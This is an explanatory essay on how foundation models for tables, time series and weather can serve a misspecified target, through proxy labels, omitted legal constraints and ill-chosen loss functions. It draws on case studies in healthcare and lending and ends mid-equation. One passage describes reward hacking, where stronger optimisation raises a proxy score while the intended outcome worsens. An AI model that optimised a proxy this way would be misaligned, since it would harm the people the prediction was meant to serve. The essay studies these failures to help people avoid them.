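# Specification gaming and alignment failures in foundation models for tables, time series and scientific data

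## The models and the alignment terms applied to them

Developers pretrain a foundation model once on broad data, and other people then use it for many tasks with little or no further training. The best-known foundation models produce text or images. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also built them for tables, for time series such as daily sales, for bank transactions and patient records, and for scientific data such as weather fields, gene activity in cells and molecular structures. These models usually output numbers, such as a 4 per cent chance that a borrower defaults or a range for tomorrow's electricity demand, and a person or program then acts on them.

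AI alignment is the study of whether AI systems do what people want. Much of its vocabulary comes from work on agents, which act in an environment and receive rewards, and it isn't obvious that this vocabulary fits a model that fills in missing table cells. But someone still has to specify what the model should predict and how to score its errors. If that specification differs from what people want, a model that satisfies it better may serve them worse.

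### The model families

In a table each row is a case, such as a past loan, and each column a fact about it. One column, the target, records the outcome that someone wants to predict. Conventional machine learning fits a function f to the table. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning for Tabular Data*, write the general objective as

min over f of Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + Ω(f)

where ℓ measures the gap between the true label yᵢ and the prediction, and Ω penalises complicated functions. The usual tool is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees each of which corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are common versions. With each new dataset the fitting starts from nothing.

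A tabular foundation model takes a whole labelled table as input and predicts the missing labels of new rows, usually without retraining. According to Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the newest of these models, TabPFN-3.5, handles up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Its strongest variant ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and beats the best non-foundation model there on 96 per cent of the test splits. Current rivals include TabICLv2, EXAONE-Tabular and Google's TabFM. Tuned conventional neural networks still lead on very large tables, and on tables where the test rows come from later dates or from unseen groups such as a new hospital, although TabPFN-3.5 matches them on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

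A time-series foundation model can forecast a series it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot forecasting. It takes the series' recent history as input and continues it without changing its parameters. Adapting to examples in the input this way is called in-context learning, and tabular models rely on it too. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, report scores from a July 2026 snapshot of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, where lower is better and a naive forecast that repeats last season's values scores 1. The best task-specific model in their comparison scored 0.816, while Amazon's Chronos-2 scored 0.485 and Google's TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.490 without being fitted to the task. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model also outperforms TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Toto-1.0 on a second collection of datasets. Newer models cited in *A Unified Scaling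 Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) include Toto 2.0 and Timer-S1. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the quantile loss that training minimises. Chronos-2 outputs 21 quantiles of the future value, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, and the loss penalises each according to how far the outcome is from it and on which side.

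Banks and hospitals also hold data that don't fit well in a table, such as dated records of card payments, missed instalments, diagnoses and prescriptions. An event-sequence model processes these records in chronological order. Developers typically pretrain it to predict events that they have hidden or cut from the end of a history, then adapt it to a task such as fraud detection. Revolut's PRAGMA and Nubank's nuFormer were developed this way for retail banking records.

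Scientific foundation models learn from measurements or simulations of nature. Many models of cells learn to predict the hidden activity levels of some genes from the levels of the others, and models of molecules often do the same with hidden atoms. A weather model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later. AIFS Single, a weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is trained to minimise the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the forecast values and the weather that followed. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a research variant that was pretrained to forecast six hours ahead on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2022. A model that only forecasts weather is a borderline foundation model, since it does one job.

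### One prediction by a prior-fitted network

Most of the leading tabular models are prior-fitted networks (PFNs). *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. For example, a lender with records of 2,000 past loans might want to know the chance that a new applicant will default. To predict the unknown outcome (y), the lender passes the table of past loans (D, the context) and the applicant's details (x, the query) to the network together.

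Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the next steps in the current model's predecessor. The network summarises each column, so that an income of 40,000 counts as high or low relative to the other incomes in the table. It compresses each row into a single vector, which for past loans also incorporates the known outcome. It then compares the past loans with one another, and the applicant with the past loans. Finally, it averages the known outcomes, giving more weight to loans whose vectors resemble the applicant's. If the loans that ended in default carry 17 per cent of the total weight, the output is a 17 per cent chance of default. With its standard settings, the software averages over eight such passes. The network's parameters do not change during this process.

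Training gives that average its meaning. Its purpose is to bring the output close to the following quantity:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here θ is one complete account of how data like these might arise, specifying which columns influence which others, in what form, and with how much noise. The factor p(y | x, θ) is the right prediction if θ is true, and p(θ | D) is how credible θ is given the table. The integral adds up the predictions of every θ, each weighted by its credibility.

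Suppose there are only two candidates, θ₁ and θ₂, and both start out equally credible. Under θ₁, default depends on income alone, which gives the applicant a 5 per cent risk. Under θ₂, it depends on existing debt, which gives a 20 per cent risk. If the 2,000 past loans are four times as probable under θ₂ as under θ₁, the credibilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and the predicted risk of default is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17.

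For realistic collections of θ nobody can compute the integral exactly, so a PFN learns an approximation in advance. The developers write a program that draws a θ at random from a prior p(θ), generates an artificial table from it and hides some of the labels. The network predicts the hidden labels from the rest of the table. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, here w, to reduce

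ℓ(w) = E[ −log q_w(y | x, D) ]

where q_w(y | x, D) is the probability that the network gave to the true label. This repeats over millions of tables. Müller and colleagues prove that the loss equals a constant plus the average divergence between the network's output and p(y | x, D), and that divergence is zero only where the two agree. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a network that outputs the integral. They also checked the approximation on Gaussian processes, one of the few cases with an exact answer, and the network's predictions came out almost indistinguishable from it.

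The result holds relative to the prior. TabPFN-3's prior is a generator of random cause-and-effect graphs, and its pretraining used no real tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy and calibration can both suffer where real borrowers behave unlike anything the generator produces. The paper's example is losses on defaulted loans, which tend to cluster at zero and at the full amount owed. The generator also usually draws the context and the query from the same process (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026, *When to Trust a PFN*), so the method assumes that new applicants resemble old ones. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift.

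The formula does not include the lender's reason for wanting y. If the lender makes a different column the target, the network will approximate the answer for that column in the same way.

### Specifications and optimisers

The intent is what the people who commission or use a system want it to achieve. The specification is everything that someone writes down to represent that intent: the target column, the loss function, the data, the evaluation score, the decision threshold and any constraints. A loan applicant wants to be approved, but the applicant's wishes are part of the intent only if the lender shares them or the law requires the lender to meet them.

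A foundation model changes who does the writing.

| Part of the specification | Bank fits its own boosted trees | Bank uses a PFN |
|---|---|---|
| Target column | Bank | Bank |
| Loss function | Bank, or the default of its software | Developer, in pretraining |
| Data | Bank's records | Developer's artificial tables, then the bank's records as context |
| Evaluation score | Bank | Developer on public benchmarks, then the bank |
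| Decision threshold | Bank | Bank |

A bank that adopts a PFN lets a company that has never seen its borrowers choose the loss function and part of the data. The choice of loss function affects the model's predictions. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* that training on squared error draws a forecast towards the mean of the possible futures, while training on absolute error draws it towards the median. For a skewed quantity such as an insurance loss, the mean and median are far apart.

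The evaluation score also depends on the purpose, even when the model and data are the same. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark BeyondArena, describes two hypothetical analysts with the same transaction data. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can fairly test a model on a random sample of them. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and has to test on transactions later than the training data, because a random sample would overstate how well the model will do.

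Several processes then optimise against the specification, and none of them requires the model to have goals of its own. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, and fine-tuning continues that training on a user's local data. Someone who tries forty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score has also optimised that score, even if no version was trained on it. In drug discovery, a search program may run a million candidate molecules through a model and keep those with the highest predicted potency, which can include molecules the model overrates. People can also optimise their own scores, as when an applicant learns that a credit score counts open credit cards and closes two of them the week before applying.

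### Telling an alignment failure from an inaccurate model

The word "alignment" has no settled meaning. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, call it an "empty signifier", and note that the big developers of language models generally use it for following instructions and for being helpful, harmless and honest. Those virtues have no clear counterpart in a default probability. A narrower sense does carry over. An alignment failure is a case in which a system does well by its specification and, for that very reason, badly by the intent. Three questions pick such cases out:

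- Did the system do well by its specification?
- Would a better optimiser of the same specification do worse by the intent?
- Is the case more than plain inaccuracy?

A hypothetical lender makes five-year loans and wants borrowers who repay in full. Because full outcomes take five years to collect, the lender uses a quicker target, which is whether the borrower missed a payment in the first twelve months. Of 1,000 applicants, half are steady earners. Six per cent of them would miss a payment in the first year, and 8 per cent would default before the end of the loan. The other half want the money to cover older debts and would pay the early instalments out of the loan itself. Only 2 per cent of them would miss a payment in the first year, but 30 per cent would eventually default.

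The lender can fund 500 loans. A crude model that cannot tell the groups apart picks 250 applicants from each. Of these borrowers, 20 miss a payment in the first year and 95 eventually default. A better model picks all 500 applicants with older debts, because they are the least likely to miss a payment in the first year. Missed payments fall to 10, but defaults rise to 150.

The better model met its specification, but being better at the specified task made it serve the intent less well than the crude model did. Its forecasts of the first year were correct. More data or a larger network would only improve those forecasts, so the remedy is to train the model on a different target column.

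If the model had instead misread incomes in a foreign currency and approved people who immediately missed payments, it would have failed on its own target, which is an ordinary bug. If a recession had doubled defaults in both groups, the model would also have performed poorly, but fitting the old loans more closely would not have caused the harm.

The question about a better optimiser is the hardest to answer from real cases, because it concerns a model that the lender may never have run. The nearest substitute is to compare weaker and stronger models under the same specification, with a separate measure of what people wanted. Even then, the answer can depend on how much better the optimiser is. A modest improvement may raise both the proxy score and the true objective, and it may take harder optimisation before the score rises while the true objective falls. That pattern is usually called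 reward hacking.

### Use in banks, hospitals and forecasting centres

Conventional models are still the standard in credit. Baesens and colleagues describe logistic regression as the reference for regulators and industry, and boosted trees as the strongest machine-learning benchmark. Information about how banks use foundation models comes mainly from vendors and the banks themselves. In May 2026 Prior Labs wrote that Creditplus Bank, part of the Crédit Agricole group, "will use" TabPFN to assist credit decisions in motor finance. The bank's version is distilled into a small conventional model trained to imitate the large one, so a tree ensemble or a small neural network would score applicants. TD Bank, in a statement that Prior Labs published, mentions an opportunity "to test" foundation models. Santander's *foundation models come to tables and time series* recommends foundation models for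 the many series in a bank that are short, sparse or new.

Other accounts describe models already in use. NVIDIA's *NeoSpace Develops Large Tabular Foundation Models for Financial Institutions* reports a system in production at an unnamed Latin American institution, where it identifies the customers most likely to take instalment credit and has affected 6 million of them. Dubach's *Inside PRAGMA* says that Revolut and Nubank both keep the weights of their event-sequence models inside their production systems. No outsider can run PRAGMA, so the evidence on how it behaves comes from Revolut's own tests.

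The TabPFN software had passed 3.2 million downloads by May 2026, but this is weak evidence of deployment because the open licence of TabPFN-3 forbids commercial and production use. TabPFN may reach more companies through the business-software firm SAP, which completed its purchase of Prior Labs on 17 July 2026 (SAP, 2026).

In medicine, these models are used mostly for research. Of the more than 200 published applications that Prior Labs collected, 98 are in healthcare and the life sciences, compared with 7 in financial services. The deployments it highlights include a company that analyses blood proteins for early signs of lung disease, but no hospitals. Accuracy may be part of the reason. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small sets of diabetes and heart-disease data but scored lower on two large collections of intensive-care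 records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

Weather forecasting has gone furthest in putting these models into operational use. ECMWF made AIFS Single operational on 25 February 2025 and runs it continuously alongside its physics-based system. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS outperforms the physics-based forecasts for the vast majority of variables and lead times.

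Documented failures in credit, medicine and forecasting mostly involve conventional predictive models, which institutions have relied on for decades. Evidence on foundation models comes mostly from benchmarks and competitions. For example, Baesens and colleagues ran 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults and found TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 the strongest on average, with the largest gains where data were scarce or defaults rare. The study is good evidence about accuracy, but it cannot show what happens when lenders act on the predictions, because none did.

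A failure in a conventional model carries over to a foundation model almost automatically if the fault lay in the target column, because a PFN given the same column approximates the same wrong answer. If the fault lay in how the conventional model was fitted, researchers have to repeat the test on a foundation model to find out whether it carries over. A failure in a foundation model may not carry over to a conventional one, which has no pretraining corpus that might have contained the test data.

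One experiment suggests how much the shared parts can matter. *Learned Sequence Representations over Raw Credit Events for Credit-Abuse Scoring* tests XGBoost and TabPFN on two descriptions of borrowers: hand-made summaries of their credit history, and features learned from the raw sequence of events. On a measure of how well a model finds rare cases of abuse, XGBoost with the summaries scored 0.068. Switching to TabPFN raised the score to 0.097, while keeping XGBoost and using the learned features raised it to 0.147.

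## Targets that stand in for what was wanted

Lenders and hospitals often can't record the outcome they care about soon enough, or at all, so they train a model on one they can record. The lender in the earlier example wanted to identify borrowers who would repay in full, but trained its model to identify borrowers who wouldn't miss a payment in the first year. The intent misspecification here is in the target variable, and predicting that variable more accurately does not remove it.

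Call the wanted quantity Z and the recorded one Y. A model that minimises squared error on Y approaches E[Y | x], the average recorded value among cases with inputs x. Its users would like E[Z | x]. Now write the record as

Y = Z + e

where e is the error in it. If e averages zero whatever the inputs, then E[Y | x] = E[Z | x], and the error is only label noise. A clerk who mistypes bills at random makes the model harder to train, but with enough bills the mistakes cancel. If the average of e depends on x, they never cancel, and a perfect model of Y reproduces them. A wrong loss function is a separate fault. There the column is right, but training draws the wrong summary from it, such as the median cost per patient where a budget needs the mean.

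Social scientists have long worked with this problem because they study things that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence and social class, which they call constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies two of their checks to predictive models. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements agree, and construct validity is the extent to which they capture the construct. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) likens poor reliability to variance and poor validity to bias, which matches the split above between label noise and a wrong target. For example, repeated ruler measurements of a person's height vary slightly, but their average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so averaging a million profiles would not remove the distortion.

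Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and describe several ways to test it. One is to compare the scores with a relevant fact that the target left out. Agreement with another score that has the same fault is weak evidence of validity, because a model that uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes will agree with other models that do the same.

### A gap that a perfect predictor preserves

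Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need. Its data has no column for need, so it predicts next year's spending instead. Doctors and insurers spend one unit per unit of need on patients in group A, but only 0.7 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. The programme admits anyone with predicted spending of 8 units or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
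|---|---|---|
| Spending per unit of need | 1 | 0.7 |
| Spending on a patient whose need is 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Need at which spending reaches 8 | 8 | 11.4 |

The last figure for group B comes from solving 0.7n = 8. A patient in group A with a need of 9 gets in, while a patient in group B with a need of 11 has spending of 7.7 and stays out. These numbers already assume that the model predicts spending perfectly, so more data can't close the gap of 3.4 units. A different loss function wouldn't close it either, because when an outcome is certain, its mean and median are the same.

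A worse predictor can be fairer. Suppose the two groups are equally large and equally ill, and the model is given each patient's diagnoses but nothing that reveals the group. Its best prediction for a patient with need n is 0.85n, and both groups qualify at a need of about 9.4. Adding postcodes, which reveal the group, cuts the prediction error to zero, but one group then qualifies at a need of 8 and the other at 11.4. This meets the earlier test for an alignment failure, because the model that better optimises the same specification serves the intent less well.

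### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents a failure of this kind in a commercial algorithm. US health systems use the algorithm, a conventional predictive model, to find patients for "high-risk care management", which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

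The hospitals want to know which patients would benefit most from the programme, and they assume it is those with the greatest needs. The algorithm uses cost as a proxy for need. Its inputs are a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Its target is total medical spending in the following year.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 with the patients' later costs and health. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, but not similar health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identifies patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had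 more severe diabetes, anaemia and high blood pressure.

The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, inflexible jobs and distrust of doctors. To measure the effect, they simulated a programme that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

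They also trained three models of their own that differed only in their training target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
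| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Anyone choosing among these models by how well they find expensive patients would pick the first, which finds the least illness. Because only the target differed between the models, this comparison is the best evidence in the study that the target caused the gap.

Human review did little to correct it. Doctors see the records of patients who score above the 55th percentile and can enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 29.2 per cent if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

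A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the study probably understates the gap. Even with a perfect measure of illness, the hospitals would still be relying on their first assumption, that an extra nurse helps the sickest patients most, which may not be true.

### What the vendor and the regulators did

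The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the inputs and training process unchanged, the new target cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. In 2019 they planned to build improvements of this kind into a future version. According to Omar's *Unabashed Bias*, however, the company publicly defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure that underserved patients received effective care.

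New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group within a day of the study's publication, asking the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*).

Federal rules from 2024 forbid hospitals and insurers to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", which Fierce Healthcare reports include tools for predicting risk and allocating resources. The text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, also requires them to look for tools whose input variables measure race, sex, age and other protected traits. This requirement would have applied to the care-management algorithm because it used age and sex. But the algorithm's fault was in its target column, which a search of input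 variables doesn't cover.

In June 2026 the US health department, HHS, announced that a federal court had struck down the gender-identity parts of these rules, but it described the core protections as still in effect (HHS, 2026). A later final rule, discussed in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), matters more here because it removes disparate impact from the department's enforcement of Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects. An algorithm that excludes race and still passes over sick Black patients is a textbook case, so the rule narrows one legal route against such algorithms.

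### What a default label leaves out

A column recording loan defaults omits much of what a lender, a borrower or a legislator might want, although default looks like a cleaner target than medical spending. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, grants that a default event seems clear-cut at first sight. A borrower either repays or doesn't, and the lender finds out.

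A loan-default label doesn't record whether the borrower could afford the loan. Someone who repays by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere gets the same label as someone who repays easily. The label also treats all defaults alike, whether the borrower loses a home or settles the debt a few months later.

The default column does not record profit either. On a five-year loan of 10,000 at 20 per cent interest, the borrower owes about 265 a month. A borrower who stops paying after four years counts as a default, although the lender has by then received about 12,700. A borrower who repays the whole loan after two months counts as a success, but has paid only about 330 in interest. A lender relying on a model that predicts default perfectly would choose the second borrower over the first, even though the first was more profitable. The column is also empty for applicants the lender refused.

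Whether each of these omissions is a misspecification depends on what the target was meant to capture. A lender that cares only about its own losses has not misspecified its target by ignoring the borrower's hardship, unless the law requires it to check.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

The law can impose conditions that no target column contains. US lenders may not discriminate by race or sex, among other traits, so what a lawful lender wants is to

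minimise L(f) subject to G(f) ≤ c

where L is the loss on predicted defaults, G is the disparity that model f causes between groups, and c is the largest disparity that the law tolerates. If the data team writes down only "minimise L(f)", training will use any column that lowers L, whatever the column does to G. The default label may be perfectly valid in such a case. The fault is an omission from the rest of the specification. Fair-lending law doesn't supply a number for c, and a lender can sometimes justify a disparity by business need, which makes the constraint hard to write but no less binding.

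In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company's model for one product used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default. An applicant's assessment therefore depended partly on whether other borrowers from the same college had repaid their loans. The office alleged that this made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, in approvals and in loan terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. A college's default rate may well help to predict whether an applicant will default, which would explain why a model trained only to predict default would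 keep using it.

The office also alleged that Earnest had trained models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". If those decisions served as the label, the models learned to predict underwriters' decisions, while the company presumably wanted to predict repayment. The office further alleged that a rule automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status. That rule was part of the written specification, so better training could not have removed it.

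Earnest agreed to drop both the rule and the college variable, write policies for its use of AI and report regularly on its compliance. The claims against the company remain allegations because the agreement was made in place of a court order, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates Earnest's algorithmic underwriting to 2014, years before tabular foundation models existed, so the case almost certainly concerns conventional models.

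In the contrasting case of Apple Card, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter in November 2019 that the card had offered him far more credit than his wife, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak joined in. New York's Department of Financial Services examined the issuing bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 residents and found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable results, according to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*.

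Many of the people who complained had expected the same offer as their spouse because they shared bank accounts and other assets, according to Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate*. In effect, they wanted the bank to score households, but it scored individuals, and the inquiry's evidence suggests that it did so legally. An outcome can therefore shock customers even if nobody left out a constraint.

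The finding is limited because comparing people with equal credit characteristics cannot detect a distortion in the characteristics themselves. The care-management algorithm would have passed a similar check, since Black and White patients with equal scores had nearly equal costs. The department also tested for unequal outcomes, but its superintendent still thought that credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed strengthening (quoted in Crowdfund Insider, 2021).

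### Whether foundation models change the problem

A prior-fitted network predicts whichever column the user names, so in the worked example it too would predict spending. No model could recover need from the spending column alone, because spending of 7.7 may reflect a need of 11 met at 70 per cent or a need of 7.7 met in full. Obermeyer made a similar point about his own case, in remarks repeated in Mic's *Popular health care algorithm shows bias against Black patients, study finds*. He said the bias could be fixed by changing what the algorithm predicts, not by building a fancier neural network.

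Obermeyer and colleagues had to train a model for each of their three targets. With a prior-fitted network, an analyst can try another target by naming a different column and running the network again. This makes it easy to check whether the choice of target changes who gets help, as long as someone has recorded the alternatives. The analyst can also easily get an impressive result before anyone has asked what the column means.

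Event-sequence models of patient records learn from proxies before any user has named a target. They are pretrained to predict recorded events, and an illness is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it and enters it. Suppose 30 per cent of patients in each of two groups will develop diabetes, and doctors will diagnose 90 per cent of the cases in one group and 60 per cent in the other. A perfect model of the records would give a 27 per cent chance of a diabetes entry in the first group and 18 per cent in the second.

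That example is hypothetical, but real records do differ in this way. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients had more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) and nearly twice as many emergency visits, but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 against 4.94). A model pretrained on such histories would learn those patterns of care along with the illnesses. Fine-tuning it on a better measure, such as blood tests given to everyone, might improve its predictions, but researchers would have to test that on an actual model.

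Direct evidence on fairness is recent and comes from benchmarks. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, present the first study of it for tabular models that learn in context. They tested TabPFNv2, TabICL and TabDPT with three ways of preparing the labelled examples that the model receives:

- removing the correlation between the input columns and the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race
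- choosing equal numbers of examples from each group
- choosing examples whose group is hard to guess from their other columns

Only the last of these consistently improved the fairness measures, with little loss of accuracy. This is convenient for a bank, which can change the examples without retraining the model.

Whether such a result helps with a bad target depends on the measure. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to find the same share of the true positives in each group, and equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. The last two measures take the label as the truth. In the worked example, a perfect predictor of who will spend 8 or more finds every true positive in both groups and makes no false positives, so it satisfies equalised odds even though group B still needs 11.4 to get in. *Patterns, predictions,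 and actions* calls fairness criteria that involve the target meaningless or misleading when the discrimination lies in the target itself. Demographic parity avoids this problem, but it would also select equal shares where one group really is sicker.

Newer work builds the fairness constraint into training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) presents FairTFM, a model trained on synthetic fairness tasks. A gradient reversal layer trains the network to form internal representations from which a second component cannot predict the sensitive attribute. Across 132 tasks, FairTFM consistently improved fairness while keeping accuracy competitive. This addresses the omitted constraint, but it also gives the developer a say in what counts as fair, even though the lender is the one legally responsible. A bank would still need to check its own approvals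 and ask whether its label, which the model treats as correct, can be trusted.

### The objection that this is human error

People chose the cost column, and the algorithm predicted cost as asked. The result can be called an alignment failure even though the mistake was human, because people supply both the specification and the intent. Much of the objection that the term blames software is right, and the repair that worked was a new target. But the term helps identify remedies that will fail, such as a more accurate model or more tests against the same column.

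The mistake was also easy to make. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and the care programmes existed partly to save money. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports Obermeyer's observation that the manufacturer, hospitals, doctors and patients had all missed the error.

Whether the target is misspecified depends on how the scores are used. A vendor could deny any misspecification, because it had built a cost predictor and the product predicted costs. That defence works when an insurer uses the scores to budget for next year, but fails when a hospital uses scores from the same, unchanged model to decide who gets a nurse. Total cost was a doubtful target even for saving money. The programmes work by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost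 would have been closer to what the hospitals were paying for.

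## Loss functions and error measures that reward the wrong forecast

A model can predict the right target column and still give users the wrong number. A single forecast has to summarise many possible outcomes, and the error measure determines which summary scores best.

Write Y for the uncertain outcome and x for the forecast. The average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])²

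The expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome Y plus (x − E[Y])². The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best forecast is the mean, E[Y]. Under absolute error, raising x slightly increases the error when the outcome is below x and reduces it when the outcome is above x. Raising x therefore lowers the expected error until the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side, so the best forecast is the median. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2011 paper by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and calls a measure consistent for the mean if forecasting the mean minimises it on average. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median. This depends only on the measure, so it holds for both boosted trees and foundation models.

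### An item that usually doesn't sell

Suppose a shop sells no units of an item on 60% of days and five units a day on the rest, and nobody can predict which days will have sales.

| Daily forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Forecast for ten days (actual sales: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 20 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 15 | 50 |

The forecast with the lowest absolute error is the median, 0, and a shop that ordered by it would never stock the item. This would be true even if the item sold 500 on each day it sold at all, since the median would still be 0. Squared error is instead lowest for the average, 2, although the shop never sells exactly 2.

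The shop may need a different number from either of these. If each missed sale costs it 4 and each unsold item costs it 1, the best stock level is the 80th percentile of demand, which is 5 here, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Stocking 5 costs an average of 3 a day, compared with 6 for stocking 2 and 8 for stocking nothing. Of these three forecasts, 5 is the most useful to the shop but scores worst on both error measures.

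If a bank scored its loan-default model by absolute error, the best forecast would be 0 for a borrower with a 4 per cent risk of default and also for one with a 40 per cent risk. Squared error and the log loss used to train prior-fitted networks avoid this problem, because the best forecast under either is the true probability.

Benchmarks of time-series foundation models now usually combine two kinds of measure. GIFT-Eval reports the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a model's absolute error by that of a naive forecast so that scores can be averaged across series in different units. The division doesn't change which forecast scores best, which is still the median, or 0 for the shop's item. GIFT-Eval also reports a score for the whole predicted range of outcomes, computed from quantiles like the 21 that Chronos-2 outputs. Amazon's fev-bench uses a similar pair.

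A model that outputs quantiles lets the user pick the 80th percentile. But a high rank for median forecasts is weak evidence that the model's 80th percentile is accurate, so the user would have to test that separately.

Percentage error, which is popular in business, favours low forecasts even more strongly. It divides each error by the actual value, so a forecast that is too low can never be more than 100 per cent wrong, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. If daily sales are equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20, forecasting the lowest outcome, 5, gives an average percentage error of 42 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the median of 10 and 64 per cent for the mean of 11.7. Percentage error is undefined on days with no sales, because the actual value is zero. If an analyst drops those days from the test, the measure can reward forecasts that are too high. For the shop's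 item, the best-scoring forecast becomes 5 every day, or 50 over ten days in which it sells 20.

### Why squared error weakens storms

Weather models forecast millions of numbers at once, and many are trained to minimise squared error. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns and will add 10 metres per second to the wind there, a forecast that puts the whole storm in one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong in both towns, for a total squared error of 200. Its average error is therefore 100, the same as for a forecast of no storm at all. Forecasting an extra 5 metres per second in both towns always gives a total of 50, so squared error favours that forecast even though it describes weather that can't happen.

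Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive its effect for a single quantity. Measure the true value as a departure from normal, in units that give it a standard deviation of 1. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecast and r its correlation with the truth. The expected squared error is then

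s² + 1 − 2sr

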